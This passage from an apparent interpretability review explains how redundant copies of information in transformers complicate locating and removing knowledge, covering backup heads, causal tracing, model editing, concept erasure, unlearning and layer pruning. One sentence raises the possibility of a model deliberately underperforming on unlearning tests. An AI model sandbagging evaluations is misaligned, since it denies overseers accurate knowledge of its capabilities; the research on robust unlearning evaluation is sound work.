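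Rushing and Nanda provide further evidence that the backups are spare name movers. Some backups copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. Others began to copy names in the Mary task when given the states that the name movers normally read. Both kinds of head thus seem to respond to the same signal, and the name movers, which mostly come earlier, usually respond first.

L10H7, L11H10, Chinchilla's late MLP blocks, the opposing neurons on ordinary text and most of the units in the true-or-false task contribute to self-repair by opposing the model's prediction less than usual, not by supplying a second copy of the missing information. In GPT-2 small, this reduced opposition and backup components operate at once. The negative heads account for 39% of the repair, which leaves at most 61% for the backups and everything else. Either mechanism could explain the increased contribution of Chinchilla's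 attention block in layer 20, whose heads have not yet been examined individually.

The backup name movers can replace the lost copy of "Mary" at the last token position only because the name can still be read at other positions. They should therefore be of little use if the name is also missing from the positions they read.

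## Why copies make information hard to locate

Removing the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small reduces the correct name's lead by only 5%, so a researcher who ran only that test would conclude that these heads hardly matter. Any two copies of the same information, whether at one token position or two, can make each other look unimportant in this way. The size of the effect depends on the test.

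### Either one, or both

Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third one that produces the output. Besides OR gates, where either component is enough, and AND gates, which need both, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe ADDER gates, where each component contributes a part. If 1 stands for the full behavior and 0 for its complete loss, the possible experiments give these results:

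| Experiment | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intact run, A ablated | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Intact run, A and B ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged run, B restored | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Damaged run, A and B restored | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second and fourth rows are identical because B works and A doesn't in both. The only difference is that ablation compares the result with a baseline of 1, while restoration compares it with a baseline of 0. Single ablations therefore find both components of the AND gate but neither component of the OR gate, and single restorations do the opposite.

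Ablating both together can tell the three gates apart. If D is the drop in the output, the interaction between A and B is

interaction = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

The interaction is 1 for the OR gate, −1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. The name movers and their backups have a positive interaction.

Real components are rarely pure gates. Backups usually compensate only in part, so a component with a backup looks less important than it is, but still looks somewhat important.

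Joint ablation requires many more runs as the sets of components get larger. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million sets of four. Researchers therefore use automated methods to find a circuit, meaning a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behavior. According to Chen and colleagues, most of these methods handle OR gates badly because they rely on damaging an intact run. Suppose either of two connections, A or B, is enough to produce the behavior. A greedy search tests connections one by one and discards those that make no difference. If it tests A first, it discards A and then keeps B, because removing B now makes a difference. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Faster methods use the intact run to estimate the effect of each connection separately, and they can miss both.

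A circuit that includes only one copy of the information can still reproduce the model's output perfectly, so its accuracy is not evidence that it includes every copy. A better check is to remove the circuit from the model and see whether the behavior survives.

Chen and colleagues propose searching in both directions, by damaging connections and by restoring them. A connection belongs to an AND gate if only damaging it matters, to an OR gate if only restoring it matters, and to an ADDER gate if both matter. The cutoff for what matters has to be equally strict in both directions, or the method will mislabel some ADDER gates. They found that OR gates in language models typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect different functions that the task requires.

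Restoration can also overcount. A state and the copy of it carried to a later layer look like an OR gate, because restoring either one is enough, even though both lie on a single path. This happens in the diffusion model LLaDA-8B.

### Causal tracing

The best-known attempt to locate facts uses restoration. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The clean run predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens makes a wrong answer likely. The last run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one state to its clean value. The indirect effect of that state is

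IE = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring states at the prompt's last token also had large effects in the top layers, as expected so close to the output. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

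Meng and colleagues tested how these states produce their effect by restoring a state while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept it, so the low-layer states act through the MLP blocks in the middle layers. The researchers concluded that these blocks recall facts about the subject and conjectured that any one of them could store a given fact equally well.

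Causal tracing only restores states, so it cannot show that those states are necessary or that the fact is absent elsewhere. The result also depends on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that a model can still recover the right completion without any restoration when given slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

The average also hides much variation between prompts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes traces that located "Paris" at layer 16 for a prompt saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the middle of a city, layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but if several layers contribute to the same fact, a small change in wording could easily change which layer has the largest effect.

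### Where to edit a fact

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. They used ROME, Meng and colleagues' own editing method, which changes one matrix in one MLP block so that the subject leads to a new answer. For each fact, they tried the edit at nine different layers and measured its success by the probability p of the new answer:

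rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

They compared this score with the tracing effect at the same layer, which ranges from 0 (no recovery of the original answer's probability) to 1 (full recovery). The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

| Predictor of the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
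| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These percentages are less striking than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noised subject, as in causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose one. GPT-2 XL and a second set of facts gave similar results.

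Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose five MLP blocks each add 1 to the logit for "Seattle", and an edit makes a sixth block add 8 to the logit for "Paris". The edit succeeds even though the sixth block had no information about Seattle. They find it puzzling that such edits work, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly. But ROME doesn't need interchangeable layers, since it optimizes the vector it writes for the layer it edits.

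A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the information is located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could produce the desired behavior as effectively as retraining the whole model.

Hase and colleagues still see value in causal tracing, which drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports that layers of LLaDA with larger tracing effects also tend to have higher editing success (a correlation of 0.98). In another model, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across many layers where the tracing effect was low. Neither correlation contradicts Hase and colleagues,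 who compared individual facts. Tracing might identify a generally good range of layers without predicting which layer is best for a particular fact.

Tracing can even suggest the wrong general range of layers to edit. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 and 3.2, the tracing effect of the MLP blocks at the subject's last token peaks in the lowest layers. Editing those layers considerably harmed the models' general abilities, so *ZeroUnlearn* edited the middle layers instead.

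One reply is that whole layers are too coarse a unit for locating facts. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons and reports more successful edits than methods that choose layers by causal tracing. But a method may edit more successfully because it chooses better what to change, even if it doesn't show where the fact was stored. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) treats whether part of a model is involved in recall as a separate question from whether it stores information that can be edited there, and supplements tracing with tests that transplant weights.

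None of these methods can be checked against an independent answer. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one localization method to define the right location is circular, because another method can score well only by agreeing with it. It offers a testbed where the location of the knowledge is known. Earlier researchers did something similar by fine-tuning only selected neurons until they stored certain texts word for word. Such tests can expose a bad method, but planted knowledge may have fewer copies than facts a model learned from many different texts.

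### Circuits that many tasks share

A circuit could pass all the tests described so far without being where a particular behavior happens, because the model might need the same components for everything it does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether circuits are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, science questions and the Mary task.

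Li and Subramani built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from individual MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much patching each component would change the answer and selected the top 10% of components. To get this estimate, they multiplied the difference in a component's output between two prompts by the average slope of the answer's score with respect to that output. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples.

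| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific. Ablating the circuit for one task damaged other tasks about as much as ablating their own circuits did. The neuron circuits were specific, but few neurons recurred from example to example. This is partly expected, since two science questions may depend on entirely different facts. It could also mean that several neurons can do the same job, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

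The circuits' contents also make the lack of specificity less surprising. Gemma 2 2B has a total of 234 heads and MLP blocks, and more than 90% of the selected components in the Gemma models were MLP blocks. Setting such a circuit to zero therefore removes roughly 20 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which would probably ruin almost any ability. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which was an attention sink.

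A second method of estimating importance produced circuits with fewer MLP blocks, but the extra loss was still only 5.4 points. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard overlap (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either) of 0.23. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The apparent location therefore depended more on the method than on the task.

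Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that a task did not share with another. For addition, this removed 95% of the model's accuracy on that task and 25% on the others, so some behaviors depend on particular components. For the other five tasks, ablating the unshared components hurt that task no more than the others. Even if removing a circuit destroys a behavior, showing that the behavior happens there therefore also requires testing how the removal affects other behaviors.

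It may also need a comparison with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that even causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found responses to social situations in a dead salmon.

### Facts spread over readable neurons

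According to a common view, individual neurons are unreadable because they respond to unrelated inputs, and neurons in different layers are hard to compare because the layers use different coordinates. If so, a fact that depends on many neurons would be unreadable too, even with a complete list of those neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examined what neurons write as well as what makes them respond. A neuron always writes along the same vector, and its activation determines only the size and sign of the contribution, as the study's second part explains. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts about two topics that have little in common, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds the token "John" for both. Neurons added two unrelated concepts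 at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact. For the Space Needle, these might be neurons for towers, Washington state and Seattle. Such neurons would be closer to an ADDER gate than to full copies of the fact, because each adds part of the support for the answer and together they add more than it needs. If ten neurons each add 0.8 logits to "Seattle" and the strongest rival has 5, removing any three leaves "Seattle" ahead at 5.6. Removing a fourth lowers it to 4.8 and changes the answer. The effect of removing just one neuron would therefore show up in a test that measures logits but not in one that only checks the answer.

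Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning in most of them. This should make rewritten copies easier to find, because neurons in different layers that write "Seattle" would use similar directions. The finding fits less well with the large changes in word directions in the lower half of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the model and method differ.

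Other recent work supports the view that neurons are useful units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that circuits need no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its MLP units, called experts, for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Because the weak neurons were ablated together, they couldn't compensate for one another, though the remaining neurons could still compensate for them.

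However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need more neurons per token to stay within the same increase in loss, although those neurons are a smaller share of the total. A list of readable neurons can therefore still be long.

The "John" neuron contributes to at least two unrelated facts, so removing it could affect both. The evidence suggests that distributed facts can be readable, but it also makes it less likely that each fact has its own location in the model.

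### What a claim of location needs

The claim "The model stores this fact in layer 15" is too vague to test. A sound claim includes which positions and layers the researchers examined, because a state they left out may contain another copy of the fact. It also includes the prompts they used, because patching results apply only to that kind of prompt, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress.

Researchers need to patch in both directions to test whether the proposed states are sufficient and whether they are necessary. If damaging each state alone has little effect, only joint ablations can show whether the states are unimportant or compensate for one another. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend damaging everything outside the proposed circuit at once to check that the behavior persists. If it does, the circuit is sufficient, but a second copy of the information could still exist elsewhere, so researchers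 also need to damage the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact.

The work on three-number sums in Llama-3-8B comes close to this standard. It identifies the last position and layers 15 and 16, and tests both sufficiency and necessity. The claim must also specify the type of problem, because those layers are not enough for short word problems.

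## Why copies make information hard to remove

Removing information from a transformer can mean erasing it from the states while the model processes a text, or changing the weights so that they no longer store it. Researchers erase information from states mainly to test whether the model uses it. Developers change weights to correct outdated facts or to delete private or dangerous knowledge. Copies make both harder, because the model can recover information erased from one state by reading another, and a fact can survive in weights that the edit didn't change.

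### Erasing a property from a state

A linear probe detects a property by taking the dot product of a state x with a direction w. Subtracting the state's component along w makes this dot product zero for every state, so the probe no longer works:

x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

A new probe may still find the property along another direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a new probe on the changed states, removes its direction too, and repeats until no new probe beats guessing the most common label. Before INLP, a linear classifier could sort word vectors into male-biased and female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier was 49.3% accurate, but a small neural network still got 85.0% right because INLP removes only what linear classifiers can find.

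INLP can also remove much more than it needs to. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated search with a formula. They proved that a linear probe gains nothing from the states exactly when the states have the same average for every value of the property. An eraser therefore only has to make these averages equal. Among all affine maps that do this, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the states least, measured by the average squared distance:

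r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average state. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions in which the rescaled states correlate with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Suppose there are four states with two numbers each, two labeled A and two labeled B:

| State | Label | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | LEACE |
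|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | A | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−3, −1) | B | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The direction that best separates the labels is (1, −1), so INLP removes it first. The A states still have a higher average than the B states along (1, 1), so a second probe uses that direction. Removing it too sets every state to zero. LEACE instead replaces the first number with the second, which has the same average for both labels, so it removes the label information and keeps the variation in the second number.

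Belrose and colleagues tried two methods of erasing 18 part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, from BERT's 768-dimensional states. LEACE erased them by removing 17 dimensions, whereas INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds and a probe could still predict the labels better than guessing.

LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear readers, however. If the A states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the B states are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both classes already average to zero, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet the product of the two numbers is 1 for A and −1 for B, and an MLP block can approximate that product. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any practical method can block every nonlinear reader without ruining the states, because in the worst case a state could hold the property in encrypted form.

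The averages also have to match only over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a linear probe could fail to detect gender across a full set of biographies but still detect it among the biographies of nurses.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative when two classes have equal averages over the whole dataset. If class A has the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and class B always has 0, both average zero, but an A value is higher than a B value three times out of four. The guarantee covers probes trained with convex loss functions, for which the rare −3 cancels out the advantage of the more common 1s.

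### One erased copy among many

Suppose a researcher erases "Mary" from position 2 of the sentence about the store, after the sixth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. This also removes the copies that the residual stream would have carried to later layers at that position, but not any copies that attention heads in the first six layers wrote at later positions. The causal mask prevents heads at position 2 from copying the name back from those later positions, so only information the erasure missed at position 2 could restore it there.

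An erasure at the last position can be undone, because heads there can attend to every other position. If the researcher erases the name there after the tenth layer, just after some of the name movers have written it, a name mover or backup head in the eleventh layer can copy it from position 2 again.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) measured how much erased information later layers of BERT recover. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase part-of-speech information from one layer, then trained new probes on the layers above. The later probes' accuracy was only about 6 to 13 percentage points lower than normal when they erased the information in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points lower when they erased it in a higher layer.

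The researchers had applied the projection to all positions except BERT's special tokens, so this recovery did not need a copy at another word. The most likely source is the word itself, since a state that still identifies "dog" allows later layers to work out again that it is a noun. The results for masked words fit this explanation. When a mask token replaced the word, BERT had to infer the part of speech from context, and erasing that information early did more lasting damage. After an erasure at the second layer, no later probe scored above 42.1%.

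A small effect from erasing a property at one layer is therefore ambiguous. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with LEACE, erasing parts of speech hardly affected BERT's word predictions until layer 8, and the effect was largest at layer 11. The predictions may not depend on the property in the lower layers, or BERT may recompute the property after it is erased. INLP's effect was largest at layer 6, but INLP also deleted hundreds of dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that LEACE passed control tests that INLP failed.

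### Erasing at every layer

To stop later layers from restoring a property, Belrose and colleagues erased it at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fitted a LEACE eraser to the first layer's input, applied it, ran the layer on the result, and then fitted a new eraser to the next layer's input. Fitting all the erasers on the unmodified model would not work as well, because each erasure changes what later layers write.

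They tried this with parts of speech in seven language models and, as a control, erased the same number of random directions. They measured the results in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Model | Intact | Random directions erased | Parts of speech erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
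| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on parts of speech. The control supports this, but the Pythia results seem too poor for the loss of parts of speech alone to explain. With part-of-speech information erased, Pythia 12B predicts text worse than a table of token frequencies does, and knowing which tokens are common requires no grammar. Some of the damage probably comes from giving the layers inputs unlike any in training. An older eraser, which does less to preserve the rest of the state, raised the figure for Pythia 12B to 4.69, so the apparent importance of parts of speech depends partly on the eraser used.

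The researchers also erased the property from each block's normalized input. In these models the skip connection branches off before normalization, so the residual stream could still carry the property past every block, even though no block could read it linearly. The researchers have not yet shown that scrubbing works for concepts much narrower than parts of speech.

### Editing one layer or several

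Erasers have to run every time the model does. An edit to the weights is permanent, and it can be very small. ROME, the one-layer method from the experiments on causal tracing, treats the second matrix W of an MLP block as a memory. The block's neuron activations at the subject's last token are the key k, and the vector that W writes in response is the value. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* explains, ROME uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that the old key produces the new value:

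W′ = W + (v − Wk)qᵀ, with q · k = 1

For any other key k′, the output changes by (v − Wk)(q · k′). ROME chooses q to keep q · k′ small for typical keys, but it is rarely zero. If q · k′ is 0.05 for an unrelated subject, the output for that subject changes by 5% of the edit.

One such disturbance hardly matters, but thousands add up. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stores many facts at once and spreads each over several layers. For GPT-J, it uses layers 3 to 8. The method first finds the change needed in the subject's state after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of this change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on, until layer 8 supplies all that remains. If the state needs to move by 6 units, each layer contributes about 1. The update for one layer is

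Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of the new facts, and R is the difference between MEMIT's target outputs for those keys and the layer's current outputs. C summarizes the keys of existing memories, so a larger C protects those memories better but makes the new facts less exact. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the methods is that ROME requires the new value to be stored exactly, while MEMIT finds the best balance between storing the new facts and preserving existing memories.

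Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 real-world facts into GPT-J and measured how often it gave the right answer:

| Method | Original wording | Paraphrase | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

MEMIT's edits mostly carry over to paraphrases, though for at least 7% of the facts, the edit worked in the original wording but failed in the paraphrase. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when researchers used MEMIT to make up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J one at a time, facts they had not meant to change deteriorated steadily.

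These scores show that a model has learned a new answer, but not that it has lost the old one. The edit may only override the old answer, which can then reappear when the wording changes. Meng and colleagues found that ROME edits facts in only one direction. An edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle" would leave "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so changing both takes two edits.

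### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning methods aim to remove knowledge without putting a new answer in its place. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that guaranteeing this is too expensive for large language models, so developers use approximations and have to test how well they work. They usually ask the model about the removed material and count wrong answers as forgetting. *Position* (2026) objects that a model can fail to give an answer even though it still stores the information.

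Recent evidence supports this objection. In a controlled study, Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) found that models that had apparently forgotten information in standard tests could still reveal it when the questions changed. In the worst case, this happened in 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). Such figures depend on what counts as revealing information. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which also tests unlearned models with adversarial prompts, counts a response as a leak if an automated judge gives it a leakage score above 0.2, so a partial answer may be enough.

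In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget material on cybersecurity. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, gives the numbers. On 1,987 multiple-choice questions, some of the models chose the right letter only about 25% of the time, no better than guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the full text of each answer, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

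The methods hid the answers in different ways. Gradient ascent trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely. With this method and three others, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers before the last layers suppress it. Other methods turn the subject matter into something like a trigger, so that text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's computation. These include the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test. A low score from one of the other nine models therefore doesn't prove the information was removed either.

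Hiding an answer is still useful against someone who merely asks for it, but the model can easily start giving the answer again. *Position* cites cases in which routine changes after training, such as storing the weights at lower precision, brought back information that a model had supposedly forgotten.

A more demanding test checks whether the facts remain in the weights. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first group. A model that knew those other facts must have kept them, since the retraining did not supply them. According to 凤凰网, accuracy on them returned to 88% of its original level. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* adds that such a test should also be hard for a model to pass by deliberately underperforming.

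Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning give the model substantial new information. A model may succeed on such a test by using that information, so its success may not show that the original knowledge survived.

### Removing more of the copies

One reason knowledge survives is that most methods change only the MLP blocks. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that some of it remains in the token embeddings. The embeddings of "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand", for example, may share a direction that relates to Harry Potter. Their method, EMBER, approximates each embedding e as a sum of such directions zᵢ with weights yᵢ and subtracts the ones related to the concept:

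e′ = e − δ Σ yᵢzᵢ

A δ of 1 removes exactly the estimated contribution, and larger values often work better. EMBER changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary per concept.

Suslik and colleagues tested the erasure of 18 concepts with four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. They then retrained each model briefly on paragraphs about the erased concept. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised accuracy back to between 70% and 76% for three earlier erasure methods, but only to 35% for EMBER combined with a method that edits the MLP blocks in a similar way. Feng and colleagues' objection may apply here, since the paragraphs could have taught the models some answers, but this would have affected all the methods.

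Before any retraining, EMBER by itself lowered accuracy on the concepts to 45.8%, while adding random noise to the same embeddings left it at 76.9%. Damage alone therefore does not explain the benefit, and the embeddings seem to contain part of the knowledge.

The same experiments show that a model can lose the ability to produce an answer but still sometimes recognize it. After CRISP, one of the earlier methods, Llama answered 4.8% of open questions about a concept correctly, but chose the right option on 36.9% of multiple-choice questions.

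Another way to remove a fact is to find every neuron that supports it. For 15 of the 18 facts that Shone and Dunlap tested, they had to change between 44 and 273 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons. When they changed the neurons that help recall the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. This removed the direct answer, but they did not test whether retraining would restore it. Changing these neurons could also damage other facts, as with the "John" neuron.

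Even a complete search of this kind can miss facts that the model can derive from others. If a model no longer links Paris directly to France, it may still store the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the tower is in the capital of France, which together restore the link. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) represents such facts as a network and looks for a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path to the answer. This gave deeper forgetting than removing the target fact alone, but it also deletes supporting facts that may be harmless.

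*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on LessWrong, argues that most unlearning methods barely change the weights, so a little retraining only has to reconnect mechanisms that are still there. Distillation trains another network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. If the new network starts from random weights, it has no old mechanisms to reconnect, though it could still learn whatever the outputs reveal. Distillation also requires another long training run.

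### Keeping knowledge out or in one place

Developers can avoid searching for copies by filtering the unwanted information out of the training data, since a model can't store information that is neither in its training data nor inferable from it. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't repair an existing model. It also depends on accurate labels, because the model can still learn the unwanted information from relevant documents that the filter misses, and discarding harmless documents by mistake removes useful knowledge from the training data.

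Selective gradient masking tolerates more labeling mistakes. *Selective Gradient Masking* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the method as a way to train on dangerous material while confining what the model learns from it to parameters that developers can later remove. The method divides the parameters into a "forget" part and a "retain" part. When a training text is labeled dangerous, only the forget part changes. After training, the developers set that part to zero.

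Unlabeled dangerous texts can change both parts of the model. But the forget part already handles similar material, so it tends to absorb the knowledge in these texts too. The method therefore works better than filtering when labels are incomplete. In Anthropic's comparison, it also preserved general abilities better for the same amount of removal.

Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining after this method as after ordinary unlearning, which is good evidence that little of it had spread into the retain part. The result doesn't show that none had spread, because a model that had never encountered the subject would also learn it with some training. A fair baseline is how much training such a model needs.

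A later version, GRAM, makes the confinement reversible. Anthropic described it in July 2026. It gives a model separate modules for different kinds of dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful applications. Developers can switch a module off for most users and leave it on for those with a legitimate need. Anthropic has measured GRAM's effects only on next-token prediction, and has not tested it on practical tasks or on its largest models.

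Confinement and filtering both require developers to decide before training which knowledge to separate. Some dual-use knowledge may also be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including removal after training, can separate the two cleanly.

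## Whether redundancy changes with model size

Researchers have studied backup heads most closely in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 3,000 times as many. A larger model has room for more copies of the same information, but it could also use that room for information the smaller model lacks.

Whether redundancy changes with model size depends on what counts as redundancy. Researchers use the term for at least four things: how similar the states are from layer to layer, how well a model performs without some of its layers, what share of its neurons it needs, and how much of the damage to one component the others offset. One of these can change without the others. For example, if a model has twice as many layers and each layer writes half as much, adjacent states become more similar and deleting one layer does less harm. But deleting half the layers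 may do as much harm as before, and the model may be no better at compensating for a lost attention head.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Most transformers can do without any one of their middle layers. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. But deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions at every model size.

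These results don't show whether larger models are more redundant. One layer is a twelfth of GPT-2 small but only a forty-eighth of GPT-2 XL, so deleting one removes a smaller part of the larger model.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) tested what share of layers could be removed from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed the block of layers whose input and output states were most similar, then briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed until the share removed reached 45% to 55% for Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for Qwen models, and then dropped to the level of guessing.

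The larger Llama 2 models tolerated more pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the smaller ones may have fewer spare parameters because they trained on more data relative to their size, or that deeper models have more layers that can be removed. The model family also matters, since Mistral 7B is about as large as the smallest Llama 2 model but tolerated less pruning.

Even in Llama-2-70B, the removed layers contributed to performance. Any amount of pruning lowered the model's scores on school math problems and a test of common sense, and its loss on ordinary text rose steadily as more layers were removed.

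Swapping two layers tests something different from deleting one. Suppose one layer writes information about names, the next writes information about dates, and neither reads what the other wrote. Swapping them changes nothing, but replacing the first with a copy of the second loses the names. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared swapping with replacement in several models and found that swapping never disturbed the output more. In two Pythia models, the gap between the two tests widened during training, as would happen if the layers took on different jobs that can run in either order. A model's tolerance to swapping is therefore weak evidence that its layers duplicate each other.

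The choice of test also affects which layers look redundant. Garcia removed the layer of Qwen3-8B that seemed most redundant, judging by the similarity of its states, and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by 9.6%. Removing the layer that did best on the swapping test raised it by only 2.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing layers by swapping worked no better than choosing them by replacement.

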